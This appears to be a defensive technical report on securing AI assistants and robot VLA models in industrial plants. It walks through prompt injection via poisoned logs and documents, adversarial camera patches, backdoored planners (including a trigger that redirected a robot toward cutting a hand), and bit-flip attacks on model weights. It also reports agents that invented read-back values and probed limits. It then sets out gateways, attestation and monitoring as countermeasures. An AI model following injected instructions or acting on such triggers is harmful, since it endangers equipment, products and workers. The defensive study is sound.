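| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The attack does not explain every dangerous command, because some models also issued them when the logs were harmless. Llama did so in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so a plant should not let it act on logs even if it trusts everyone who can write to them. Claude Opus 4.6 issued slightly fewer dangerous commands with poisoned logs than with harmless ones, although it sometimes copied the attacker's command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the attacker's command, but the poisoned logs still appear to have affected it, since it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials with poisoned logs and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs.

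Telling the eight models to report their findings without carrying out fixes cut the copying rate to 1.9% or less for seven of them, but Llama still copied commands in 30.0% of trials. This instruction would suit an assistant that only answers questions, but the assistant in the example is supposed to change a setpoint.

*LogJack* used cloud logs, and its test software intercepted the agents' commands instead of running them. The agents could propose almost any command, so Shah notes that the results are an upper bound for agents with fewer powers. The plant assistant can change only one number, so a poisoned shift note might ruin a batch but could not make the assistant reprogram the PLC.

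In a 2025 demonstration, *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a simple imitation of a Siemens SCADA system. The blogger asked the model to summarize a PDF that contained an instruction in white text on a white background. The model wrote the summary and switched on a simulated pump. In the scenario, an engineer tired of confirmation requests had already set the program to accept such commands automatically. The damaged machinery described in the post is fictional.

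*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, a follow-up by the same author, describes getting six models, including GPT-5, to switch on a pump in another imitation SCADA system. The larger commercial models required different hidden text, and GPT-5 took more effort. The agent had no permission checks, and the post doesn't say how many attempts failed. These demonstrations show that text from outside a plant can lead to an equipment command when the same assistant reads the text and controls the equipment, but they don't show how often this would happen.

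### False sensor readings

An attacker can also falsify a measurement. Someone near the machine may do this by disturbing the sensor or its surroundings, for example with the laser pulses that Feng and colleagues describe for lidar. Changing a reading after it leaves the sensor usually requires access to the wiring, network or software that carries the data. The attacker needs to know very little about the AI model but must understand how the process will respond to a false value.

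If the sensor in the example tank reads 5 °C too low, the PLC heats the liquid until the reading reaches 60 °C and the true temperature is 65 °C. The assistant and the operators see a normal value, and the thermostat does not react because its own sensor still reads far below 80 °C. The largest error that can stay hidden depends on the checks that compare the reading with other measurements.

If only the assistant's copy of the reading is false, for example because an intruder feeds the assistant old records, the PLC still has the true temperature and correctly carries out the assistant's mistaken setpoint change. An investigator would need both copies of the reading to discover the cause.

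Some VLAs rely on images alone, while others also take in joint or gripper positions, according to Li and colleagues. If a model uses joint positions, a false one can change the next movement even when the camera image is genuine. The packing cell's VLA uses only images, so the equivalent attack is on its cameras. If an attacker froze the image, the VLA would receive the same scene every tenth of a second and might keep ordering the same movement until the arm hit something.

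The evidence for this route is weaker than for patches and text. Li and colleagues include the robot's state among the inputs an adversary can exploit, but their example is a backdoor in the model, not a falsified reading in a running robot. The effects described here follow from how control loops work, and no measured attack rate supports them.

### Backdoors planted before delivery

Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each action the demonstrator took. In the notation above, training increases the sum of log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) over all the recorded steps.

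This procedure does not distinguish between honest and malicious demonstrations. If a few demonstrations pair an unusual object or word with an action the attacker wants, the model can learn that pairing too. Because the trigger is absent from the normal demonstrations, the model can pick up the hidden behaviour without getting noticeably worse at its ordinary work, and a plant could run hundreds of acceptance tests without seeing it.

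An attacker may need to alter very little data. In *TrojanTO*, Dai et al. (2026) planted backdoors by changing 0.3% of the recorded action sequences. They attacked models that learn from recorded sequences of states and actions, not VLAs, so the same share might not be enough to compromise the packing robot. Checking every demonstration would still be difficult, because one widely used collection contains about a million of them from 21 institutions, according to Li and colleagues.

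*MuTRAP* (2025) applies the idea to a language model that plans a robot's tasks. Researchers at Binghamton University, who presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, planted a backdoor in a mobile robot's planner and asked the robot to bring an apple to a cutting board and slice it. When the request ended with the letters "CF", the planner replaced slicing the apple with cutting a hand, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up a plastic knife and aimed it at a plastic model of a hand. The team has also developed a system that checks plans for dangerous steps.

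*MuTRAP* learns a distribution of triggers, so blocking one known word may leave others that work. The project's demonstration page shows two runs on a real robot, one with the trigger and one without. They show that a changed plan can reach a moving machine, but they are too few to establish how reliably it does so.

A trigger can also be something the camera sees. In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a robot system that uses a vision-language model. In their examples, the compromised system reversed the objects in its instructions, so that "Put rubbish in bin" became "Put bin in rubbish". A similar reversal in the packing cell might make the arm lower the carton onto the bottle.

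The attack requires influencing the model before delivery and presenting the trigger later, but different people could do the two steps, years apart. In the packing cell, the trigger might be a mark on a carton or two extra letters in a production order that resemble a product code. Those letters could also appear in an order by accident. The plant should therefore ask its supplier where the base model and the demonstrations came from, and who could change them.

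### Fixed cameras and known models

One objection to this research is that the attackers had unusually favourable conditions. In both tests on real robot arms described above, the camera was fixed, and the attackers targeted models that anyone can download and study. A factory robot may run a different model, and its surroundings will change during the day.

The point about cameras applies less to many factories, which also bolt their cameras in place. The packing cell repeats one task in front of two fixed cameras, so it resembles the laboratory more than a household robot would. Glossy labels and afternoon sun could still make a patch fail if it was designed under other conditions.

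In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about known models. They designed a patch using a policy called FastWAM, then tested it unchanged on four policies they had not used to design it. They also tested a random pattern of the same size. Each robot had a fixed camera and another on its wrist, so the patch also had to work from a moving viewpoint. The table gives the share of successful runs in LIBERO, with 400 runs for each policy and condition. The last column shows one of two versions of the patch; the two versions performed similarly.

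| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used in the design) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

On the four unfamiliar policies, the designed patch reduced success by 37.5 to 55.5 percentage points more than the random one. An attacker can therefore do considerable damage without a copy of the target model, at least in this simulator. The patch may transfer because many VLAs start from similar pretrained visual encoders, but the experiment did not test this.

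Other patches transferred less well. When Liu, Lin and colleagues adapted an earlier method called TAPDreamer to the same test, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 84.8% of runs, less than three percentage points below its success rate with a random pattern. Their own patch also worked unevenly. On tasks that depend on spatial relations, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 80% of runs with their patch and 88% with the random one.

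The patch's position mattered as much as its design. It was a 25-centimetre square placed beneath the object the robot had to handle. When the researchers moved it to three other places on the table, LaWAM's success rate rose from 36.8% to between 81% and 91%. In tasks with two objects, they could choose which one the robot mishandled by moving the patch from one to the other. Only 7 of 300 runs of these tasks succeeded, and in about 90% of the failures the robot had already handled the other object correctly.

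These results are a reason not to rely on an undisclosed model for protection. They don't show that a patch will transfer from one plant to another, because all five policies worked in the same simulated scenes, and the designers knew the camera settings and distances. Liu, Lin and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but their main text gives no success rates. For the packing cell, it makes sense to control what people can leave under or beside the bottles and cartons, where a patch would be most effective.

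The objection applies less to text. Samarakoon and colleagues printed notes that required no knowledge of the model's internals, and rearranging the table made little difference. The notes' success still depended heavily on the model. A note disguised as a system update succeeded in 86% of trials on GPT-4o, 68% on Gemini and 2% on Qwen. Models released since then may respond differently again. The packing plant's update service could replace the assistant's model overnight, so the plant should repeat its injection tests after every model update, using both harmless and malicious notes.

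## Limiting which commands the AI system can issue

Newer models may follow planted instructions less often, but test results don't justify assuming they never will. The plant must also limit what a misled assistant can do. Engineers usually start with accounts and permissions, then divide the network and authenticate the messages that cross it. The last control is the command gateway, which sits directly in front of the equipment.

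CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, covers much of this groundwork. Under zero trust, the system checks every request by identity, context and risk, even if it comes from inside the network, and designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The guide warns against applying office security measures unchanged in a plant, because a failed login that locks an operator out of the controls for a hot tank is a safety problem. It therefore calls for documented emergency access, possibly through special accounts that are short-lived and strictly audited.

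### Accounts and permissions

Every person, device and AI agent needs a separate account. The assistant in the example has one, but the operators share theirs, so the records can show that a person changed the setpoint but not who. CISA also advises against connecting the office and plant account systems directly, because an intruder with stolen office credentials could use the connection to enter the plant. The assistant's account should therefore exist only in the plant's system, even if the office IT department bought the software.

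An agent's account identifies the program that holds the credentials but does not guarantee how the model will behave. After an update, the new model signs in under the same name and inherits every permission. Credentials that expire at least force a regular review. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a way for language models to control small devices in which each session carries a signed token that lists the permitted kinds of action and expires after a set time.

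Each permission also needs to apply only to the agent that received it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several agents redesigning a battery's cooling plate. The design agent's permission to edit the drawing does not authorize the simulation agent to start a calculation, even when one hands its work to the other. If the bottler later adds a scheduling agent, that agent should not be able to change the tank's temperature just by sending the assistant a message.

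Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. CISA extends this to individual data points in a PLC. The assistant could then write the tank's setpoint but not the heater's power or the alarm limits, and the prediction model could write nothing. A sensible default is read-only access, with each write permission added after a review. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters that let AI assistants use industrial protocols and have a setting that disables writes. With this setting on, the Modbus adapter refused a write in all 30 trials. The trials used scripted commands and simulated devices, and did not test whether a language model could find a way around the setting.

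The plant could also split the assistant in two. One part would read the shift notes and answer questions through a read-only account. The other would change the temperature setpoint but receive only numbers and fixed codes, so a contractor's sentence could not reach it directly. This would make the assistant less useful, because the second part would miss any genuine warning in the notes.

### Zones and the links between them

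Permissions are little help if an intruder can connect directly to a controller that accepts commands from anyone. Engineers therefore divide the network into zones with different security needs and restrict the links between them, which standards such as IEC 62443 call conduits. A conduit is usually a firewall or a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

*Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed with separate zones for the business systems, the production machines and the insecure older devices, and a buffer zone between the office and the plant. The experimental AI assistant sits in the business zone. CISA recommends that data flow mostly outwards from OT, with as few inbound connections as possible. If an assistant only answers questions, a data diode can enforce the outward flow. An assistant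 that changes a setpoint needs an inbound link, and the command gateway belongs on that link.

In the example installation, the firewall in front of the PLC would accept connections from the gateway and the SCADA server, and from the engineer's laptop only during planned work. Operators' commands from the SCADA server would still bypass the gateway. The plant could send these through the gateway too, but if the gateway failed, operators could not turn the heater down from their screens. Repeating the 60 to 75 °C limit in the PLC's program would restrict their commands without this risk, but would not stop an intruder who can replace that program.

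CISA also wants each zone to keep running its critical functions without outside networks. This makes it easier to cut a link during an attack, because the PLC can hold the last setpoint while the assistant is offline. The separation between zones needs regular testing, since a misconfigured switch or an overly permissive firewall rule can join two zones that the diagram shows as separate.

### Authenticated messages

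Even on permitted links, a receiver needs to verify who sent each message and whether anyone altered it. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, can support both checks. Programs identify themselves with certificates, sign their messages and can encrypt them, and the server controls which values each user may read or write. Signing would stop the attack in which the assistant sends 61 and someone on the network changes it to 71. The protection depends on configuration, because OPC UA also has a mode with no message security.

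Robots often use the Robot Operating System (ROS 2), software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages on named channels. ROS 2 usually relies on a messaging standard called DDS, which has a security extension that can authenticate each program, encrypt the traffic and restrict which channels a program may use. Unless someone turns on the extension, which is off by default, any program that joins the robot's network may be able to publish a movement command.

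Older equipment may support neither. Traditional Modbus has no authentication, and the secure version dates only from 2018. Sain and colleagues placed an emulated Modbus temperature controller in an isolated zone and built a server that connects it to the rest of the plant through OPC UA. The round trip took less than 2.6 milliseconds, an insignificant delay for a heated tank. But messages between the server and the controller remain unprotected, so an intruder inside the isolated zone can still send commands.

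### The command gateway

The controls so far establish who may send a command. The gateway examines the command itself. For the example installation, its rules might be:

| Check | Assistant | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Setpoint between 60 and 75 °C | Gripper inside the packing area |
| Rate of change | At most 1 °C in ten minutes | At most half a metre per second |
| Machine state | Tank full; heater in automatic mode | Cell in automatic mode; no operator pause |
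| Approval | None within these limits | An operator starts each order |

The check on machine state matters because a command that is safe in one state can be harmful in another. For example, a setpoint of 70 °C suits a full tank but could damage the heater in an empty one.

Someone who understands the process has to write the rules. The Modbus adapter built by Xavier and colleagues rejects any number outside 0 to 65,535, the range that a 16-bit register can hold. It detected the invalid values in their tests, but it would accept 95 °C even in a process where that temperature is dangerous. The rules should also cover units, because a model that means 72 °F may send 72 to a device that works in Celsius. Yang's protocol attaches a unit to every number for this reason.

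Yang also tested how a gateway handles bad commands from a model. Five language models received malicious prompts about a smart lamp that could change its brightness, change a text label and reboot. Yang ran the resulting 675 commands through the gateway's checks. The gateway refused all 138 commands in the test of unauthorized reboots. With the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and outside tools, all 138 passed the basic format checks.

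Prompt injection was harder to block. The gateway refused 125 of 160 commands (78%). Most of the 160 put the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and the 35 that passed all satisfied the rules for a valid label. An earlier version had no rules on the length or content of text and refused only 30% in the first experiment. Yang added the rules after seeing that result, so the 78% is weak evidence of how well a gateway would block attacks its designer has not anticipated.

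A gateway also protects only the commands that go through it. In Yang's design, the device accepts any message that reaches it by default. This keeps the device cheap, but an intruder with direct access to the network can bypass the gateway, so the zone boundaries have to block that access.

Changing the gateway's rules can be as dangerous as changing the PLC's program. CISA recommends that engineering, safety and operations staff review every change to an OT system or its access policies, and that the plant back up the system immediately before and after each change. A rule that lets the assistant request 95 °C should go through the same review.

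### Harmful commands from a legitimate account

Suppose a contractor's shift note leads the assistant to request 75 °C. The identity checks all succeed because the assistant signs in with its own account and its message carries a genuine signature. The assistant also has permission to change the setpoint. The contractor does not, but has used the assistant's permission to make the request. This is known in computer security as the confused-deputy problem. The gateway cannot solve it by relying on the assistant to report whose request it is carrying out, because a manipulated assistant may report this incorrectly.

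The gateway's limits still reduce the damage. The gateway rejects a setpoint of 95 °C whatever the assistant has read. It permits 75 °C because the bottler also makes a product that needs that temperature, but the product now in the tank spoils above 72 °C. If the setpoint starts at 65 °C, the rate limit spreads the change to 75 °C over 100 minutes. The setpoint passes 72 °C after 70 minutes, and the liquid does so somewhat later. Operators and detectors therefore have a little over an hour to notice the unauthorized rise before the product starts to spoil.

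The gateway must apply the rate limit to the total change over the previous ten minutes. If it checked each command separately, the assistant could change the setpoint by 10 °C within a minute by sending ten requests for 1 °C each. The gateway must also read the current setpoint from the PLC, because operators can change the setpoint without going through the gateway. The limit should not slow operators down when they need to lower the temperature in response to an attack.

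A tighter limit for each product would stop this attack. The gateway could allow no setpoint above 70 °C while the sensitive product is in the tank. The limit would then depend on the product name in the production-order system. Anyone who could edit that name could restore the wider range, so the plant would need to protect the name as carefully as the setpoint.

The limits are less effective for the arm because each movement can stay inside the packing area and below the speed limit while the sequence as a whole drops a bottle. Wang and colleagues' framework for industrial agents therefore separates approval of single actions from approval of their combination. Checking a whole packing sequence requires a model of the task, which is much more complicated than comparing a temperature with 75.

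### Checking again at the moment of execution

A command can pass every check and still be wrong by the time it takes effect. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model planner that decides to restart a conveyor. Before the command arrives, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed, but it could now start the conveyor while the operator is working on it.

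One solution attaches conditions to each command. The command includes the time of the planner's decision, how long it remains valid and the facts it relies on, such as the line running. It may proceed only if the time since the decision is within the limit and those facts still hold at the last check. If the software cannot read the state of the plant, it refuses the command. Supervisory stop commands skip these checks, and emergency stops use separate safety equipment.

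The tests compared this method with simpler ones. When an operator paused the line before a restart command was released, checking only the command's age let every outdated restart through, while checking the line's current state blocked them all.

The location of the last check matters because a gateway normally works from a slightly out-of-date copy of the controller's state. In one experiment, a gateway checked restart commands and sent them to an emulated controller at about the same time as a pause arrived. The controller acted on a paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials. When the controller itself made the check, in the same 10-millisecond cycle that carried out the command, this never happened in 1,100 trials.

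The zero follows from the design, and the 567 depends on when the researchers inserted the pauses, so neither number predicts what would happen in a factory. The length of the gap is more useful. On the emulated plant network, at least half of the pauses inserted 6 to 16 milliseconds after a command was sent had no effect on it. On a local wireless network, the interval was 20 to 40 milliseconds. The tank cannot warm noticeably in that time, but an arm may already have started to move, so the robot controller should make the last check itself.

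A pause can also make a command outdated, even after the cell is running again. Suppose someone pauses the packing cell, moves a carton and resumes. A movement the VLA chose before the pause is now based on the carton's old position. In experiments by D'Agati and colleagues, a controller that checked only whether the line was running carried out 285 of 1,000 commands after such an interruption. The controller can instead number each change in its state. Each command carries the number the gateway last received, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since changed. With this method, the controller carried out none of the 1,000.

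Version numbers can also block valid commands. If every sensor update counts as a change, and updates arrive at random, the share of valid commands refused is 1 − e^(−λΔ), where λ is the number of updates per second and Δ is the time in seconds between the first and last checks. For a tank reading that changes about once a second, a 10-millisecond delay would block about 1% of valid commands, and a one-minute delay for human approval would block nearly all of them. D'Agati and colleagues avoided this by counting only changes that make a stated condition true or false. In a replay of data from a hydraulic test rig, counting every update blocked 37% of valid commands, while their narrower rule blocked none.

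This method does not by itself protect against a manipulated assistant. D'Agati and colleagues assume that the programs sending commands may be faulty but not malicious, and their prototype does not authenticate them. A manipulated assistant could leave out a condition that would block its command. In the tests, a restart command without a condition on the line's state went through after every pause, until the researchers added a policy that attached the condition to all restart commands. In the example, the plant's staff should write the conditions, and the gateway should record the time of each request instead of relying on the time the assistant reports.

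The experiments used software controllers with no physical inputs or outputs, so the design still needs a trial on real plant equipment. The computing load seems manageable, since one processor core on a small embedded board checked about 150 commands a second. The design is for separate commands, such as restarting a conveyor, and the tests did not cover a VLA's continuous stream of movements.

Someone also has to check what each command actually did. In the cooling-plate example of Wang and colleagues, the design software reports that it has saved the file, but the channel that should have been widened is still 1.5 millimetres wide. Their prototypes made no hazardous changes in 29 test cases, which they describe as conformance to a fixed set of cases, not as a probability of safety. Even if the cases had been a random sample, a system with a true failure rate of about 10% would pass all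 29 about 5% of the time. The tests also involved engineering design tools, not the control of a running plant.

A simple form of this check is to read a value back after writing it. Ganie, Ezzini and Marazi (2026) did this in *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices*, using a system in which a language model configures industrial devices. In three of 15 runs, the check at deployment caught an incomplete configuration that had passed the earlier validation. For the tank, the gateway should read the setpoint directly from the PLC, because Joo and Kim found that an agent can invent a read-back value.

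### What refusals and logs can show

A sudden series of refused commands is a useful warning. If the assistant has worked between 60 and 68 °C for months and then requests 95 °C three times in an hour, someone should find out why. The cause may be harmless, as it was in Joo and Kim's trials. An attacker can also learn the limits from refusals, as those agents did. The gateway can therefore give the assistant a brief refusal and keep the detailed reason in a log that the assistant cannot read.

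The absence of refusals is much less informative. When Yang's prompts asked for an impossible brightness, the gateway refused only 11% of the resulting commands, mostly because the models had already replaced the value with a permitted one. If a manipulated assistant requests 75 °C, the gateway doesn't refuse the command, and the log records a valid change by an authorized account.

The gateway should record in that entry the old and new setpoints, the product in the tank and the result of each check. The assistant's server should keep the documents the assistant read before the request. With both records, an investigator could connect the change to the contractor's note. D'Agati and colleagues also keep separate entries for authorizing a command, releasing it and confirming its effect, because an approved command may never reach the machine.

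Comparing logs can reveal commands that bypassed the gateway. Every setpoint change in the PLC should match an entry from either the gateway or an operator's screen. A change with no match suggests that someone has connected to the PLC directly. This works only if the logs are stored where an intruder on the plant server cannot edit them. It would also miss an intruder who uses the SCADA server to forge an operator's command.

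### Human approval

An operator may know something the gateway doesn't, such as that today's product spoils above 72 °C, and can then reject a request for 75 °C even though it satisfies every rule. Approval is most useful when this knowledge comes from outside the assistant. If the approval screen shows only the assistant's explanation, a manipulated assistant can present the contractor's false claim as a good reason. The gateway should therefore create the screen and show the current setpoint from the PLC, the final temperature requested and the product's limit.

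Showing the operator the final temperature prevents a manipulated assistant from dividing a harmful change into small ones. An operator may approve ten separate 1 °C increases, but a single request to go from 65 to 75 °C is easier to question.

Approval takes time, and the plant can change while the request waits. D'Agati and colleagues used an event log from a job shop, a factory that makes many different products in small batches, to count how often the chosen machine stopped being idle before a delayed command would have reached it. With a one-minute delay, this happened in less than 1% of decisions in most of their scenarios, but with a one-hour delay it happened in between 5% and 43%. The log comes from one factory, so the rates may differ elsewhere. In the example, an operator might approve 75 °C for one product just before the line switches to another. The gateway should therefore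 repeat its checks after approval, and the approval should expire.

The harder problem is that operators may approve requests out of habit. Suppose the assistant requests 40 changes a day and one in 1,000 is malicious. The operator would see a malicious request about once every 25 days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Few people would examine each request closely, and some might automate their approval, like the engineer in veganmosfet's scenario. D'Agati and colleagues treated approval as a source of delay and did not test how carefully people decide, so their results do not include an error rate for human approval.

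Requiring approval only for rare and consequential commands should help. The bottler could let the assistant make changes up to 70 °C without approval and require an operator's approval above that. Refusing should be as easy as approving, and unanswered requests should expire. Operators can't approve individual arm movements, because the VLA issues ten a second. They can approve the start of a packing order, but the limits on each movement have to work without waiting for a person.

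## Verifying that the running software and model are the approved ones

The gateway's limits protect the tank only while the gateway runs the rules the plant approved. Someone with the plant engineer's password could raise the assistant's limit from 75 to 95 °C, and an intruder who controlled the update service could replace the model that moves the arm. The plant therefore needs evidence of what each computer is running. It gets this evidence from a chain of checks that starts when a supplier releases a file and continues while the machine works.

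### From the signed file to the loaded model

The checks rely on a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one weight in a model with seven billion weights changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

The supplier hashes the model file and signs the hash with a private key. The cell computer checks the signature with the matching public key before it installs the file. A valid signature shows that someone holding the supplier's key signed exactly this file, but not that the plant approved it. An attacker could still install an old, properly signed version with a known flaw.

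Secure boot applies the same check when a computer starts. A small program fixed in the hardware verifies the next program's signature before running it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The chain often ends there, so the plant has to extend it to the program that runs the model and to its weights.

Before loading the weights, the cell computer hashes them and compares the result with the approved value for the exact version in use. Suppliers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, and this changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), trusted hardware issues evidence that links the hash of a quantized model to the hash of the original. The cell computer also needs to hash the settings, because someone who altered the numbers that convert the VLA's output into centimetres could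 change every movement without changing the weights.

### Remote attestation and the approved values

A compromised computer can simply report that it passed these checks. Attestation gives another computer a way to verify the claim, using security hardware that the main software cannot control. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which in the packing cell would work like this:

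1. A verifier, running on a separate computer, sends the cell computer a fresh random number.
2. The cell computer's security hardware combines that number with a hash of the software it recorded at start-up, and signs both with a key that never leaves the hardware.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificates, compares the hash with the approved value and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.

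Without the random number, an intruder could record a valid report, alter the software and then send the old report again. Verifiers can mishandle this number, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports such a weakness in a reference implementation that other developers may build on.

The approved values must not be stored only on the cell computer, because an intruder who can replace the model there can probably also replace the value it is compared with. The verifier should hold them under an account that the plant engineer doesn't use for daily work. The supplier should send them by a different route from the update service, because whoever controls that service could otherwise deliver an altered model with a matching hash. The cell computer may keep a signed copy so that it can start when the network is down.

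A valid report covers only what the hardware measured. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which the hardware measures a program containing a safety filter before the AI agent loads, so the report identifies the filter but not the agent. If the cell's hardware measured the program that runs the VLA but not the weights that program fetches later, verification would not detect swapped weights.

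Few plants could introduce all this quickly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that running models in attested hardware at commercial scale requires key-management infrastructure that does not yet exist for AI systems. Securing a single packing cell is a much smaller job, but an older PLC may have no suitable security hardware.

### Changes to the weights after loading

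Checking a model file at start-up does not establish what is in memory hours later. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes its weights once at start-up and reuses that hash in the evidence for every later answer. It relies on isolated hardware to keep the weights unchanged in between. On an ordinary computer, an intruder with administrator rights could edit the loaded weights, and the start-up hash would still match.

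An attacker can sometimes change memory without such rights. Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a cell, and accessing one row of cells very frequently can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer. Only some cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), so the attacker must first map them on the target machine. The model file on disk can stay intact. *BitHydra* (2025) explains that operating systems keep recently used files in memory, so a program that loads the model later may receive the altered copy.

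The damage depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of 1.5 changes it by about one ten-millionth, while flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In *GPUHammer* (2025), a program sharing an Nvidia A6000 graphics card with image classifiers flipped single bits in their weights. The worst of 50 attempts per model cut accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. Two of the four flips tested did this kind of damage, and the other two had almost no effect. The card's error correction was off, and two other Nvidia cards showed no flips.

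Weights stored as 8-bit integers are less fragile, because one flip can change the integer by at most 128. An attacker can still choose the flips that matter most. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, ranked every bit by its expected effect on the robot's movement and flipped those at the top. The table gives task success in the LIBERO simulator:

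| Model and tasks | Unaltered | Selected flips | 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 88% | 0% after 3 flips | 80% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 50% | 0% after 1 flip | Not tested |
| π0, spatial tasks | 70% | 0% after about 100 flips | Close to unaltered |
| π0.5, spatial tasks | 93% | 0% after 300 flips | 97% |

Three bit flips barely changed each of OpenVLA's movements, but the errors accumulated over about 200 steps. π0 and π0.5, which build each movement through a series of small corrections, took many more flips to disrupt. On a real arm running π0.5, 100 selected changes reduced success at placing a block in a bowl from 14 of 20 attempts to none, while 100 random changes left it at 16 of 20. In that test, a collaborator wrote the altered values directly into the model. Nobody has yet shown the whole attack on a robot, from disturbing the memory to making the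 task fail.

Gao and colleagues also tried to make the failure appear only when the camera saw a checkerboard pattern, but the robot stopped working without the pattern too. *FlipVLA* (2026) reports a more selective attack, in which an altered version of OpenVLA-OFT completed 98% of ordinary runs but only 10% of runs with the trigger present.

Rowhammer is still a low priority for the packing cell, because the attacker must run a program on the cell computer, and an intruder with that access may have easier ways to cause harm. Rowhammer matters more if the plant lets another supplier's software share the graphics card. Error-correcting memory is a sensible precaution, although *BitHydra* cites attacks that flipped bits despite common correction schemes.

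### Checking memory while the model runs

Gao and colleagues estimate that protecting all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model, with one check byte for every eight bytes, would take about 0.9 GB, plus time for verification. They therefore tested protecting only the most sensitive 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights. The robot still succeeded in 60% of runs after 100 bit flips chosen from the remaining weights. The same approach failed on π0, even with 14% of the weights in its movement-generating part protected.

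*SANAI* (2026) stores the check bits inside the weights, which saves the extra memory. Its preferred design detects any single flipped bit in a block and raised no false alarms over 100 images. An alternative design cannot detect a flipped sign bit, which would be a serious weakness in a robot because 96 of the 100 changes in the real-arm experiment were to sign bits.

Another approach, used in *AttestLLM* (2025), is to check a few randomly chosen layers of the model whenever a trusted timer fires, which it does regularly, and reset the device if a check fails. Suppose one of a model's 32 layers has been altered and the system checks two each minute. The chance of missing the altered layer is (30/32)¹⁰, or about 52%, over ten minutes and about 2% over an hour. This may be fast enough for the assistant and the slowly warming tank, but the arm could break many bottles in ten minutes.

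### Unauthorised changes inside a PLC

PLCs increasingly run other applications alongside the main control program, for jobs such as diagnostics and cloud connections, and these applications often share the control program's variables. A compromised diagnostic application could raise the tank's setpoint from 60 to 66 °C without going through the gateway. The control program's hash would stay the same, and 66 °C is within the permitted range.

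*MARS* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) checks which application changed a variable. The operator first lists the applications allowed to write to each variable. Before deployment, MARS runs the applications on a virtual PLC, a software version of the controller that records which application writes to which variable. During operation, a second virtual PLC runs the same applications on the same inputs alongside the real PLC. The real PLC needs no modification.

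When a variable changes on the real PLC, MARS looks for the same change on the virtual PLC in the same control cycle, the one before or the one after. A single match identifies the application responsible, and MARS checks whether that application belongs to W_v. If there is no match, the change happened only on the real PLC, as it would if malware stayed inactive on the virtual one. MARS then lists the applications that ran on the virtual PLC during those three cycles and reports a violation if none of them belongs to W_v, even if it cannot identify which one was responsible.

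Abbas and Xu tested 15 attacks on a model factory, a chemical process and a water-treatment system. In one attack, a diagnostic application marked a good workpiece as rejected before the tag reader had finished, and the plant discarded it. MARS detected all 15 attacks before deployment. It also detected the attack in all 150 runs where it appeared only on the real PLC. It correctly named the application responsible in 140 of those runs and identified several possible applications in the other ten. Two other methods ignore which application wrote the data. The one that monitors the process detected four of the 15 attacks, and the one that monitors network commands detected three.

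The median time to a decision was 24 to 33 milliseconds, depending on the system. None of the 59,810 normal updates caused a false alarm. If those updates were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.005%, or about four false alarms a day for a variable that changes every second.

The perfect detection rate depends partly on the test. In every run where the attack was absent from the copy, all the suspected applications lacked permission. If a permitted application had run in the same few cycles, MARS could not have determined whether the change was legitimate. It also misses values that an attacker writes and restores within one cycle, and any misuse of a permission that an application has. The plant must keep the virtual PLC and the list of permissions up to date.

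### Recovering a PLC's control logic

An intruder may change the control program of a programmable logic controller (PLC) or the firmware beneath it. Verifying a PLC's code often requires special hardware or the vendor's help, and a change made just after a check can go unnoticed. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) compares the PLC's commands with its usual logic, without needing its code.

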